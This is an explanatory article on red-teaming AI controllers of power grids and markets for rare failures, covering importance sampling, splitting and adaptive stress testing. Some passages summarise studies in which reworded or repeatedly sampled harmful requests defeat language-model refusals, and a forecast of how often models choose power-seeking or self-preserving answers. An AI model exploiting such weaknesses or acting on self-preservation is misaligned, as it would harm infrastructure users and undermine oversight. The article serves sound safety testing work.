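# Rare-event red-teaming of AI systems that control power grids and financial markets

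## What is rare-event red-teaming, and how much infrastructure does AI control?

Rare-event red-teaming is the deliberate search for unlikely but very damaging failures in an AI system that runs, or helps to run, critical infrastructure. A red team is a group or program that tries to make a system fail before an attack or accident does. In rare-event red-teaming, it looks for failures too improbable to turn up in ordinary testing, such as a switching decision that turns one lost power line into a regional blackout, or a burst of selling that leaves a market without buyers. Power grids and electronic markets are natural places to look for such failures because small errors there can spread faster than people can react.

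The controller is the AI system under test, whether it acts alone or proposes actions to a human operator. The adversary is the person or trained program that chooses disturbances to make the controller fail. A disturbance is anything the adversary or nature may change, such as a lost line, a false reading, a delay or a large order. In a typical exercise, the controller operates a simulated grid or market, the adversary picks disturbances within agreed bounds, and the team records which sequences end in a blackout or a crash. The bounds are necessary because an adversary free to disconnect every power station would always win, and the team would learn nothing.

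### Neighbouring kinds of test

A red team starts from a bad outcome and looks for conditions that lead to it. Software testers, by contrast, ordinarily check a program's output against a specification. This works badly for a controller that learned its behaviour from data, because no one specified the right action for every state of the grid, and the cases engineers think to test tend to be ones they have already prepared for.

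Penetration testers, with the owner's permission, try to break into a computer network and report the weaknesses that let them in. A red team does not have to break into the network to find conditions that could cause a blackout, because a heat wave, a stuck sensor and a message that arrives two seconds late can all occur without an intruder. The two kinds of work overlap when an intruder could cause the disturbance, for instance by falsifying the sensor's reading. Red teams that study controllers often assume the break-in has succeeded and examine what follows.

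A familiar form of red-teaming is trying to get a chatbot to give a forbidden answer, such as instructions for making a weapon. A tester can usually judge such an answer by reading it. Failures of a grid controller are harder to see, because each action may look sensible to an experienced engineer even though the actions together use up the grid's spare capacity.

AI can also be either the system under test or the tester. Researchers at NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly called NREL, can attack AI models inside an isolated emulation of an energy system, according to the laboratory's *Security of Artificial Intelligence*. When the adversary is itself a trained program, AI is the tester as well. Sometimes the people are tested instead. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), an Idaho National Laboratory guide for utilities considering AI, lists a training tool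 in which generative AI invents emergencies for human operators, including edge cases they would hardly ever meet at work. The guide classes the tool as "Future State", meaning mostly conceptual.

### How a power grid stays in balance

The wires of a grid store almost no energy, so generators must supply at every moment what customers draw. Frequency shows whether they do. The rotors of conventional generators turn in step, at a speed that gives 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply the rotors give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, and the frequency falls; a surplus speeds them up. Just after a power station fails, the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

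$f_0 \Delta P / (2E)$ hertz per second,

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ the missing power and $E$ the energy stored in all the rotors. Take a 50-hertz grid whose rotors hold 120 gigawatt-seconds and which loses a station of 1.2 gigawatts. The frequency drops by a quarter of a hertz each second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 hertz, the level at which continental European grids start to disconnect customers automatically, in four seconds. Other generators and batteries therefore respond within seconds and without human help. Slower controls bring the frequency back to normal over the next several minutes, and operators adjust the output of power stations on a cycle that runs from about five minutes to an hour.

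Lines also have a thermal limit. Current heats a conductor, which expands and sags towards the trees or structures below. This takes minutes, so operators can often tolerate a moderate overload for ten or twenty minutes while they look for a remedy. They can raise output at one station and lower it at another. They can also change the grid's topology by opening and closing switches in substations so that power takes different paths. They cannot send power down a chosen line, because it divides among all available paths according to their electrical properties. If one line drops out, its neighbours pick up its load almost at once, which can overload one of them and cause it to fail too. Engineers use the term "cascade" for a chain of failures in which each one overloads or disables the next component.

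Relays are the fastest part of the system. A relay measures current and voltage at one place and, when it detects a fault, disconnects the equipment to protect it from damage, usually within about a tenth of a second. A simple relay has no information about the rest of the grid, so it may disconnect a line when the other lines are least able to carry its power.

Operators guard against all this with the N-1 criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any single component. Every few minutes, software simulates the loss of each important line, transformer and generator in turn. If one of those losses would overload something else, operators adjust the grid before it happens. After a real loss, the grid may no longer meet the criterion, and operators must adjust it again under time pressure. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for North America, gives them at most thirty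 minutes to correct the overloads that could spread most widely.

The N-1 criterion has an obvious gap in that it doesn't cover the loss of several components together, which engineers call N-k for k components. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single losses to check but nearly 50 million pairs. A less obvious gap is that the usual N-1 study tests whether the equipment could carry the load after a failure, but not whether an AI controller would respond well. A grid can therefore pass the study and still black out because its controller responded badly to a failure.

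### How an electronic market works

Most electronic markets use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is 99.98 and the best offer to sell is 100.02. Anyone who wants to sell immediately must accept 99.98, and if the order is larger than the offers at that price, the rest sells at lower prices. If buyers want 1,000 shares at 99.98 and another 1,000 at each cent below that, an order to sell 5,000 clears five price levels and lowers the best offer to buy to 99.93. The exchange's computers match such orders in microseconds to milliseconds.

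Many of the standing offers come from market makers, firms that quote both a buying and a selling price and earn the gap between them. They revise their quotes in milliseconds or less. When prices swing, a market maker risks buying just before the next fall, so it widens the gap or withdraws, which leaves sellers with fewer buyers when they most need them.

Leverage adds pressure that builds over hours. Suppose a fund has 10 million dollars of its own, borrows 90 million, and holds 100 million dollars' worth of shares. Its broker requires the fund's own money to make up at least a tenth of the holding. If the shares fall by 5 per cent, the holding is worth 95 million, the debt is still 90 million, and the fund's own stake has halved to 5 million. The broker then makes a margin call, a demand for more money. If the fund has no more, it must sell 45 million dollars' worth of shares, almost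 half the holding, to get back to a tenth. The deadline may be the next day or, in a crisis, within hours. Those sales push the price down further and trigger margin calls at other funds, in a loop much like a cascade on a grid.

Exchanges interrupt the loop with circuit breakers, rules that halt or slow trading when prices move too far too fast. Except near the end of the day, US stock markets stop trading for fifteen minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day. Individual shares have tighter limits and five-minute pauses. The pauses give people time to find out what happened, cancel faulty orders and bring in new buyers.

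### Learned controllers and older automation

Relays and circuit breakers work automatically by comparing a measurement with a threshold that a person chose, so they don't need the kind of AI that red teams now worry about. Confusion between such automation and modern AI inflates many claims about AI in infrastructure, because the label "AI" has a long history in the field. NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) notes that energy systems have used AI for decades, if one counts expert systems, which imitate a specialist through if-then rules. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners from five other countries made a similar distinction in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Their guidance separates logic-based automation from machine learning, in which algorithms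 learn from data without explicit programming. "Operational technology" is their term for computers that control physical equipment.

An engineer can read a rule and work out which inputs will trigger it. But a learned controller's behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can list the conditions under which it goes wrong by inspecting them, so a red team has to search for those conditions by experiment.

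Researchers who study grids and trading train many of their controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. At each step $t$ the program observes the state of the system, takes an action, and receives a reward $r_t$. Training adjusts how the program chooses actions to raise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of future rewards, where $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. For a grid, the designers might subtract the cost of each adjustment and impose a large penalty for a blackout. But training estimates the expected reward from the situations the program encounters, so it can miss rare dangers. If a dangerous combination of events arises once in a million simulated days and training covers 100,000 days, the program has about a one in ten chance of encountering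 it. If it never does, the penalty for the resulting blackout has no effect on training, however large it is.

An LLM agent is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, connected to tools that let it take actions, such as a power-flow simulator or a channel for placing orders. It needs no special training for each task, so it is easy to try, but it creates two difficulties for testers. First, developers usually build randomness into the model's output, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so the same situation can lead to different actions and one successful run proves little. Second, the agent takes in alarms, news and messages as text, so an adversary can also disrupt it by manipulating that text. The agencies add that LLMs can fabricate plausible information, and they conclude that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational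 technology.

### Three degrees of control

How much harm a controller can do depends on what stands between its output and the equipment. The lowest degree of control is advice, where the controller supplies a forecast, summary or suggestion and a person decides what to do. The next is approval, where it prepares a specific action that takes effect only after a person accepts it. The highest is autonomous action, where the output takes effect by itself, although a person may watch and intervene later. A system that people can only override counts as autonomous, because its mistakes go through unless someone notices them in time.

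The time available for a decision often determines which degree of control is possible. A person can consider a proposal to relieve an overloaded power line because the line takes minutes to heat. Responses to falling grid frequency and a market maker's quotes happen too fast for a person to approve each one. For these fast decisions, AI can either advise another program or take direct control within fixed limits.

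In the control rooms of large grids, AI mostly gives advice. aLLarMa, a tool from the US power industry's research institute, lets operators ask plain-English questions about alarm and network data and helps them pick out the critical alarms (EPRI, 2026). In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi (2026) showed a similar alarm dashboard from NLR that runs its AI model on the premises. GridCompanion, an assistant built by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, helps staff with analysis and does not intervene in the running of the grid, according to VDE (2026), the German association of electrical engineers. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, likewise describes machine learning as decision support that gives its operators insights and recommendations (*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). Forecasting is the most mature use. Jones and colleagues rate AI forecasts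 of demand and renewable output "Ready Now" as of 2025, their label for products that many utilities have already deployed. They rate the consequences of an error as moderate because people have hours to correct a bad forecast.

Most ambitions for AI on transmission grids, especially for changing grid topology, involve an AI system recommending actions for a human to approve. Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE, the French transmission operator, argued in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020) that operators face more information, uncertainty and coordination than the existing style of supervision can handle. AI4REALNET (2026), a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, adds that conventional control-room tools are physically sound but can be too slow to find a good topology in real time. It proposes that AI make recommendations while humans remain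 accountable. But if the usual tools are too slow to find a good topology, they may also be too slow to check one thoroughly, and an operator with only a few minutes may have little to go on besides the AI system's past record. Under those conditions, human approval offers less protection than it appears to.

It is unclear how widely real control rooms use such tools. NESO, the British system operator, counted 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States with topology optimisers that were partially developed and operational, and judged the technology to be at an early stage. The count covers automated optimisation in general, which can use conventional mathematics to search through switch positions without any learned component. It is therefore a poor guide to how many grids use AI to propose switching.

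Autonomous action exists at the edges of the grid. Jones and colleagues rate as "Ready Now" platforms that coordinate thousands of small resources, such as home batteries, solar panels and car chargers, and dispatch them automatically to keep the local network within its limits. They also list systems that learn customers' habits and control smart devices at times of peak demand. They class the dispatch platforms as a high-consequence use, since wrong instructions when the grid is under strain could disrupt voltage and frequency, and the errors could cascade across several local lines. These platforms are the strongest evidence that AI already acts on electricity supply without a person approving each step, but the catalogue groups prediction, optimisation and control under one heading and does not state how much of the dispatch a learned model decides. At the level of individual equipment,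 some modern industrial controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as local load balancing, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and to red-team their AI systems regularly. AI systems that carry out switching on a national transmission grid without human approval are so far confined to simulators.

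Trading looks more automated, but it is harder to tell how much of it AI controls. The most detailed description comes from *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, based on discussions with practitioners at its member firms. In the most common use they described, an AI model forecasts prices or volumes as advice to a conventional algorithm, which splits and times the orders. Some firms give AI more control, letting AI analytics choose the venue for an order or divide a large order into pieces. FMSB found no fully autonomous, market-facing use of AI and no generative AI in direct trading.

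Here, "not fully autonomous" means under human supervision, which in FMSB's sense consists of monitoring, the power to intervene, and limits on price, order size and total position that are enforced outside the AI model and block any order that breaches them. Nobody approves each order that an automated router sends. On the scale above, a router that selects venues by itself acts autonomously within those limits. Testing the model without the limits would exaggerate the danger, but a red team that assumed they prevent all harm would miss any that the model can do with orders that each comply. FMSB also describes a more independent system, in which two firms let reinforcement-learning agents set quotes for corporate bonds, but the example is hypothetical and isn't evidence that anyone trades this way.

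Officials give a similar picture. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June as the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but warned that this "could change quickly". Her description of current use came from FMSB's review, which relies on firms' own accounts, so the speech and the review are not independent evidence. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee said in April that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that pose a risk to the whole system, CNA reported. *AI in capital markets*, by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, also describes the period before AI trading agents are "deployed at scale" as a time for supervisors to prepare.

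The trade press makes bolder claims. Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* describes "fully autonomous trading algos" at the Dutch bank ING. The phrase could mean learned agents that devise their own trades, or execution algorithms that run without a human trader, which banks have had for many years. In electricity trading, which links power grids and financial markets, Jones and colleagues rate AI bidding as "Emerging", meaning still in pilots or early use. They expect its errors to cause financial losses before they interrupt anyone's power supply.

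LLM agents that devise and carry out trading strategies with little supervision are thus also still a prospect, but they may be closer than the self-driving transmission grid. Market infrastructure already accepts orders from machines at any speed, and a firm can give an agent more freedom without rebuilding physical infrastructure such as substations. Breeden said that relying on a person to be in the loop for every action of an agent is unlikely to be realistic.

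## Why does ordinary testing miss rare failures, and how can their probability be estimated?

Suppose a team runs an AI grid controller through 10,000 simulated days and sees no blackout. The controller may be safe, but one that fails once in 10,000 days would also have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. If the runs are independent and each has failure probability $p$, the chance of no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest $p$ at which a clean record is still plausible, $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n$, or about $3/n$. Statisticians call this 95 per cent upper bound the rule of three.

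For 10,000 clean days, the bound is 0.0003 a day, or one blackout in about nine years, which no grid operator would accept. Lowering it to one in a million a day would take three million clean days, or more than 8,000 years of simulated operation. Those days must also be independent. If the simulator keeps reusing the same three years of weather, the extra runs add much less evidence than the same number of independent days would.

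### Counting failures directly

The rule of three gives only an upper limit. To estimate $p$ itself, the team can divide the number of failures by the number of runs, a method called plain Monte Carlo simulation. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a tiny probability, the error only means something as a share of $p$, so we divide by $p$:

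$$\text{relative error} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}$$

For a relative error of 10 per cent when $p$ is one in a million, $n$ must be about 100 million. At one second per run, that would take a single processor about three years. Since $pn$ is the expected number of failures, the formula requires enough runs to expect about 100 failures, however rare they are. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that $p$ may be as low as one in a billion for safety-critical systems, which would require 100 billion runs.

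Testing every combination of failures instead would take too many simulations. A grid with 59 lines has 1,711 pairs of lines, 32,509 triples and 455,126 quadruples. The team could easily test every pair once, but the controller's response also depends on demand, weather and earlier switching. Testing each quadruple in every hour of a year would take about four billion simulations.

Random testing covers these combinations very unevenly. Suppose each line fails independently with a probability of one in a thousand per day, and the controller mishandles three of the 1,711 pairs. No line fails on 94 per cent of simulated days, and one of the three dangerous pairs fails on about three days in a million. Random testing therefore spends almost all its computing time on days when none of the dangerous pairs fails.

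### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means simulating bad conditions more often than they occur and correcting for this in the estimate. Let $f(x)$ be the real probability density of the conditions $x$, and $g(x)$ the density from which the team draws instead. Each failure then counts as $f(x)/g(x)$ rather than as 1:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ causes a failure}\}$$

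If the team makes a condition a thousand times more common in testing than it is in real operation, each failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test distribution $g$ gives a nonzero probability to every condition that can cause a failure.

In a toy case, the stress on a grid is a single number that follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grid fails when the stress exceeds 4.75, which has a probability of about one in a million. If we instead draw from a bell curve centred on 4.75, half the draws cause a failure. Each failure is weighted by its probability density under the original curve divided by its density under the new one. A draw just above 4.75 gets a weight of about 13 millionths, and a draw at 5, which is rarer in reality, gets about 4 millionths.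 Harmless draws count as zero, and the average over all draws is about one millionth. This method needs roughly 540 runs for a relative error of 10 per cent, while plain simulation needs 100 million.

More failures do not always make a better estimate. With the curve centred on 8, nearly every draw causes a failure, but the team would need about 94,000 runs. Most of those draws are far more extreme than needed to cause a failure and get almost no weight in the estimate, so the few near 4.75 largely determine the result.

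A real controller faces a sequence of disturbances, so the weight is a product of one factor per step. If a false reading really occurs in 1 per cent of steps and the team raises this to 10 per cent, each false reading multiplies the weight by 0.1 and each step without one multiplies it by 1.1. Corso and colleagues show that the terms for the simulator's physics are the same under both densities and cancel out. The team can therefore compute the weight without knowing how the controller or the grid model works internally.

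Importance sampling requires the real probabilities of the disturbances it changes. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines a black-box problem as one in which the system's logic may be unknown, but the team must know the distribution of inputs and be able to alter it. A grid operator may have decades of records from which to estimate how often power lines fail, but nobody has comparable records of the orders a hostile trader would place to confuse a particular trading agent.

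### Splitting

Splitting estimates a tiny probability as a product of larger ones by restarting simulations that come close to failure. The team first chooses a score for closeness to failure, such as the load on the most heavily loaded line, and sets a series of rising levels. It runs simulations from ordinary conditions and saves those that reach the first level. It then restarts copies of them with fresh random disturbances, records what share reach the next level, and continues until some of them fail. If $A_k$ means reaching level $k$ and $A_K$ is the failure itself,

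$$p = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_K \mid A_{K-1})$$

If each of six stages has a probability of 0.1, their product is one in a million, and a probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate. With $m$ runs per stage, each stage adds about $0.9/(0.1m) = 9/m$ to the square of the relative error, so the six add about $54/m$. For a 10 per cent error, this sum must equal 0.01, which requires 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in all.

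In practice the number is higher, because copies of one saved simulation share a past and tend to fail or recover together. Splitting also depends on a score that rises before the failure. For example, a controller might handle every overload well until one particular alarm leads it to open the wrong switch. The load on the lines would not predict this error, so restarting the most heavily loaded simulations would not help the team find it. When the score does work, the team can use splitting without guessing in advance which disturbances are dangerous.

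### Learning where to sample

Importance sampling leaves the choice of $g$ to the team. That is easy when everyone knows the danger starts at 4.75, and hard when the controller learned its behaviour from data. The cross-entropy method learns $g$ from the simulations themselves. In the version that Corso and colleagues describe, the team:

1. draws a batch of conditions from the current $g$ and simulates them;
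2. ranks the runs by severity;
3. sets a temporary threshold that only the worst tenth, say, exceed, but never sets it beyond the real failure threshold;
4. refits $g$ to the runs above the threshold, weighting each by $f/g$ so that likelier conditions count for more, and starts again.

In the toy case, with very large batches and the width of the curve held fixed, the centre of $g$ moves from 0 to about 1.8, then 3.3, 4.8 and 4.9. More than half of the fourth batch exceeds the failure threshold of 4.75, although a first batch of a thousand would almost certainly contain no failures. Refitting reduces the cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between $g$ and an ideal distribution that would produce only failures, in proportion to their real likelihood.

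### The failure region nobody sampled

All these methods can dangerously underestimate the probability of failure if they miss a region where failures occur. Suppose the toy grid also fails when the number falls below −4.75, just as a real grid can suffer from too little demand as well as too much. The true probability is now two in a million. A team that samples around +4.75 will still report one in a million, with a 10 per cent error bar, because its draws fall below −4.75 only about once in $10^{21}$ runs. The estimate is still right on average, since such a draw would count for nearly a quadrillion ordinary failures, but in practice nobody will ever see one. The team calculates its error bar from the draws it made, so the region it missed has no effect on the bar.

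The missed region may also be the larger one. If the lower threshold is −4 instead, failures on that side have a probability of about 32 in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of 32. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error a team would calculate from a realistic number of samples almost certainly stays modest.

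Corso and colleagues tested methods for estimating failure probability on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it. Random pushes disturbed the rod for 20 time steps, and it could fall to the left or to the right. From five million plain simulations, the researchers estimated the failure rate at about 2 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method 50,000 runs and repeated every trial ten times. One method, which trains the sampling distribution much as reinforcement learning trains a controller, tended to find only the falls to one side when it used a single distribution. Its estimates averaged 51 per cent too low but varied by only about two percentage points between trials, so repeating the analysis would not have revealed the error.

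With two distributions, each able to specialise in one side, the average error fell to 4 per cent. But adding distributions does not always work well: when the pushes came in a few fixed sizes, the ordinary cross-entropy method's estimate was still about 50 per cent too low with four. A pendulum is also known to have two sides, whereas nobody knows how many separate ways a learned grid controller can fail. A search that aims for the single likeliest failure, as adaptive stress testing does, may never move on from the first one it finds.

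Running plain simulations alongside the targeted ones is a precaution that takes little computation. In the case with the lower threshold at −4, 100,000 plain runs would have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one failure from the neglected side. Even if they produced no failures, however, by the rule of three, missed regions could still have a total probability of up to 3 in 100,000.

### Estimates with a guarantee

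In response, Arief and colleagues propose Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, a method that calculates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an exact estimate. The team starts with a sample of safe and failing conditions from any search method and trains a neural network to separate them. The team then widens the area the network labels dangerous until every condition still labelled safe is no worse, on any measure, than some condition they tested and found safe. The widened area contains all the real failures, along with some harmless conditions.

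Next, an optimisation program finds the most likely point in the dangerous area, then the most likely point in the part the first doesn't cover, and repeats this until the whole area is covered. Importance sampling around all these points then estimates the probability of landing anywhere in the area.

The guarantee is that the estimate $\hat{p}$ will rarely be much too low. For a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a risk $\delta$ that the team chooses,

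$$P(\hat{p} < (1-\epsilon)\,p) \le \delta$$

The number of runs needed for this grows only as a power of $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the failure probability, whereas plain simulation needs a number proportional to $1/p$. The bound still holds if the neural network is poor, but it will be looser and may be too loose to be useful.

The guarantee holds only if the team knows the distribution of the inputs and that distribution is light-tailed, which roughly means that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as they do on a bell curve. The failures must also be orthogonally monotonic, meaning that if one condition causes a failure, so does any condition that is at least as bad on every measure. The heating of a power line fits this assumption well, since more current is always worse. A learned controller may not fit it, because it might respond correctly to a severe overload, which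 featured heavily in its training, but fail to respond to a milder one. The guarantee is therefore least secure for the learned controller, which is the part of the system that a red team most wants to test.

### Rare outputs of language models

An LLM agent is even harder to test this way, because its inputs and outputs are text and there is no single number to shift from 0 to 4.75. Researchers have begun to adapt the same methods to language models.

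*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study, compared ways to estimate how often a very small model would produce a particular token (a word or piece of a word) in response to random text of a specified kind. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran the model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true values, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity without having to find an input that produced the token. Both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton also point out that a team can turn any red-teaming method that finds failures into a probability estimate if it can compute the importance-sampling weights. They acknowledge that their test case was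 artificial, since a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied a form of splitting to the internal activity of the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, and extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. Splitting came closest to the true probabilities on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Its estimates were sometimes far too low because the distribution they had assumed for the internal activity fitted badly in the tails. When they penalised underestimates heavily, extrapolation scored best. That scoring seems right for infrastructure, because an estimate of zero could persuade an operator to connect a dangerous controller.

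Developers of large models have a related problem, because a test may cover a thousand prompts while the public will send billions. In the Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample how likely the worst prompt in a large set was to trigger an unwanted behaviour. They measured this probability, $q$, for each prompt in the sample. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the highest values the score $-\log(-\log q)$ should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

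The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the average error on a logarithmic scale was larger, a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but excludes every other way of giving the same instructions.

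They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. For the worst instructions, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average. This test is closer to the concern about an agent in a control room, though choosing an answer from a list is still quite different from operating a grid.

Sampling repeatedly from a single prompt can also reveal failures that one answer misses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models trained to refuse them. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

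To estimate such probabilities, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the change with importance weights. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Innocuous rewording could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, in one case raising the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. The researchers' check used 10,000 plain samples, too few to confirm the lower figure, but plain sampling did support the high estimates for the worst rewordings. If grid agents are equally sensitive, a failure rate measured with one wording of an alarm may not predict the rate with another.

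The alteration requires access to the model's internals, which a utility that rents the model from a developer won't usually have. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text that the model produces. The researchers took a tiny model trained to write children's stories and searched for passages that were very hard to read, repeatedly rewriting the end of a story and favouring versions with extreme scores. By generating about as much text as 4.2 million ordinary stories, they could estimate the frequency of passages orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling could reach. Doubling the length of the search changed some of the estimates for the rarest passages by almost their full value, so the researchers trust only the order of magnitude of these estimates.

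All these experiments measure single responses, but an agent running a grid acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Angell and colleagues describe how importance sampling could extend to several turns, with one weight per turn, but leave testing this to future work.

### When the largest losses have not happened yet

Even a perfect estimate of $p$ leaves out the size of the failure. Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large blackouts are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and David Newman found that the sizes of recorded North American blackouts roughly follow a power law, in which frequency falls by a constant factor each time the size grows tenfold.

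Suppose blackouts affect between 10,000 and 100 million customers, and each tenfold increase in size makes them ten times rarer. Blackouts of one to ten million customers are then a tenth as frequent as those of 100,000 to one million, but ten times as large, so both groups contribute equally to the expected loss. The same holds for every tenfold range, so half the expected loss comes from blackouts that affect more than a million customers. Only one blackout in a hundred is that large, so a red team that has collected 20 blackouts has an 82 per cent chance of having seen none of them. In that case, the average loss in its sample would be far too low, and the team could not tell this from the sample. Cascades are the main reason to expect blackouts this large on a grid, so a team that stops each simulation at the first overload will miss most of the loss.

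### Chance and choice

Every probability so far assumes that disturbances arrive at random, but an intelligent attacker chooses them. In the 59-line grid whose controller mishandles three pairs of lines, one of those pairs fails by chance on about three days in a million. Suppose an attacker can also disconnect any two lines and strikes on average once in ten years. If the attacker picks lines at random, the attacks add only about one dangerous outage in two million days. If the attacker knows which pairs the controller mishandles, every attack works, and the probability of a dangerous outage is about 270 in a million per day, roughly a hundred times the rate from chance alone. The controller is identical in both cases, and simulating it cannot determine what the attacker knows or how often they strike.

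Research on language models has the same limit. Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts resemble the ones they tested, and they warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Wu and Hilton argue for studying rare failures partly because an adversary can make a rare input common.

A probability of failure under attack is therefore valid only for a stated model of the attacker, which specifies what they can change, what they know and how often they try. The effort a successful attack takes is often more informative to report. Someone with a copy of the controller and a simulator could try pairs of lines in random order and would find a dangerous pair after about 430 attempts on average, without touching the real grid.

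## How do automated searches find rare failures?

Trying pairs of lines in random order works on a 59-line grid because there are only 1,711 pairs. Many failures need a longer sequence of disturbances, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with length. An adversary who can disconnect one line or none at each of ten steps can choose from roughly 600 quadrillion sequences. An automated search makes this manageable by using the results of earlier simulations to choose the next one.

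### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing is a search, usually by reinforcement learning, for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. The controller stays fixed while the adversary, here a second program, learns how to make it fail. To test a grid controller this way, a team would:

1. build a simulator that can start from a given state of the grid and advance one step at a time, with the controller running inside it;
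2. list the disturbances the adversary may choose at each step, such as a lost line, a false reading or a delayed message, and give each a probability;
3. define failure, for example as the loss of supply to more than 5 per cent of customers, and set a time limit;
4. let the adversary choose a disturbance at each step, after which the controller responds and the simulator reports how probable the disturbance was and whether the grid has failed;
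5. score the run, adjust the adversary so that it makes high-scoring choices more often, and start again.

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020), the reward at each step is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached failure} \\ -\big(\alpha + \beta f(s)\big) & \text{if time has run out without a failure} \\ -\big(g(a) + \eta h(s)\big) & \text{at any other step} \end{cases}$$

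Here $s$ is the state of the simulation and $a$ is the adversary's disturbance. The adversary receives no penalty if it reaches failure. If time runs out first, it receives a large penalty $\alpha$ plus a further penalty that grows with $f(s)$, the distance from failure. For a grid, $f(s)$ could be the spare capacity on the most heavily loaded line. A near miss then scores better than a run in which every line has ample spare capacity, so the adversary can improve before it has caused a blackout.

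The third line penalizes the adversary for each disturbance along the way. The penalty $g(a)$ is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log P(a)$, so less probable disturbances receive larger penalties. (The paper's text describes $g$ as proportional to $\log P(a)$, but given the minus sign in the formula, that would reward improbable disturbances, the opposite of the paper's stated aim.) The last term, $\eta h(s)$, is an optional hint to speed up training.

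Suppose the adversary finds two ways to black out the grid in three steps. The first uses one large shock, such as the sudden loss of a whole substation, with a log-likelihood of −18. Its other two steps are uneventful and add almost nothing to the total. The second uses three moderate shocks with a log-likelihood of −4 each. Adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the totals are about −18 for the first path and −12 for the second. The second path therefore gets the higher reward. It is $e^{6}$, or about 400, times as likely as the first, although an engineer asked to name the greater danger might well have picked the loss of the substation.

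The size of $\alpha$ matters too, because an uneventful run that never fails scores about $-\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 10, doing nothing would score better than either path to a blackout, and the adversary would learn to do nothing. In an example with a balancing pole, Koren and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10,000, so almost any path to failure scores better than a run that never fails.

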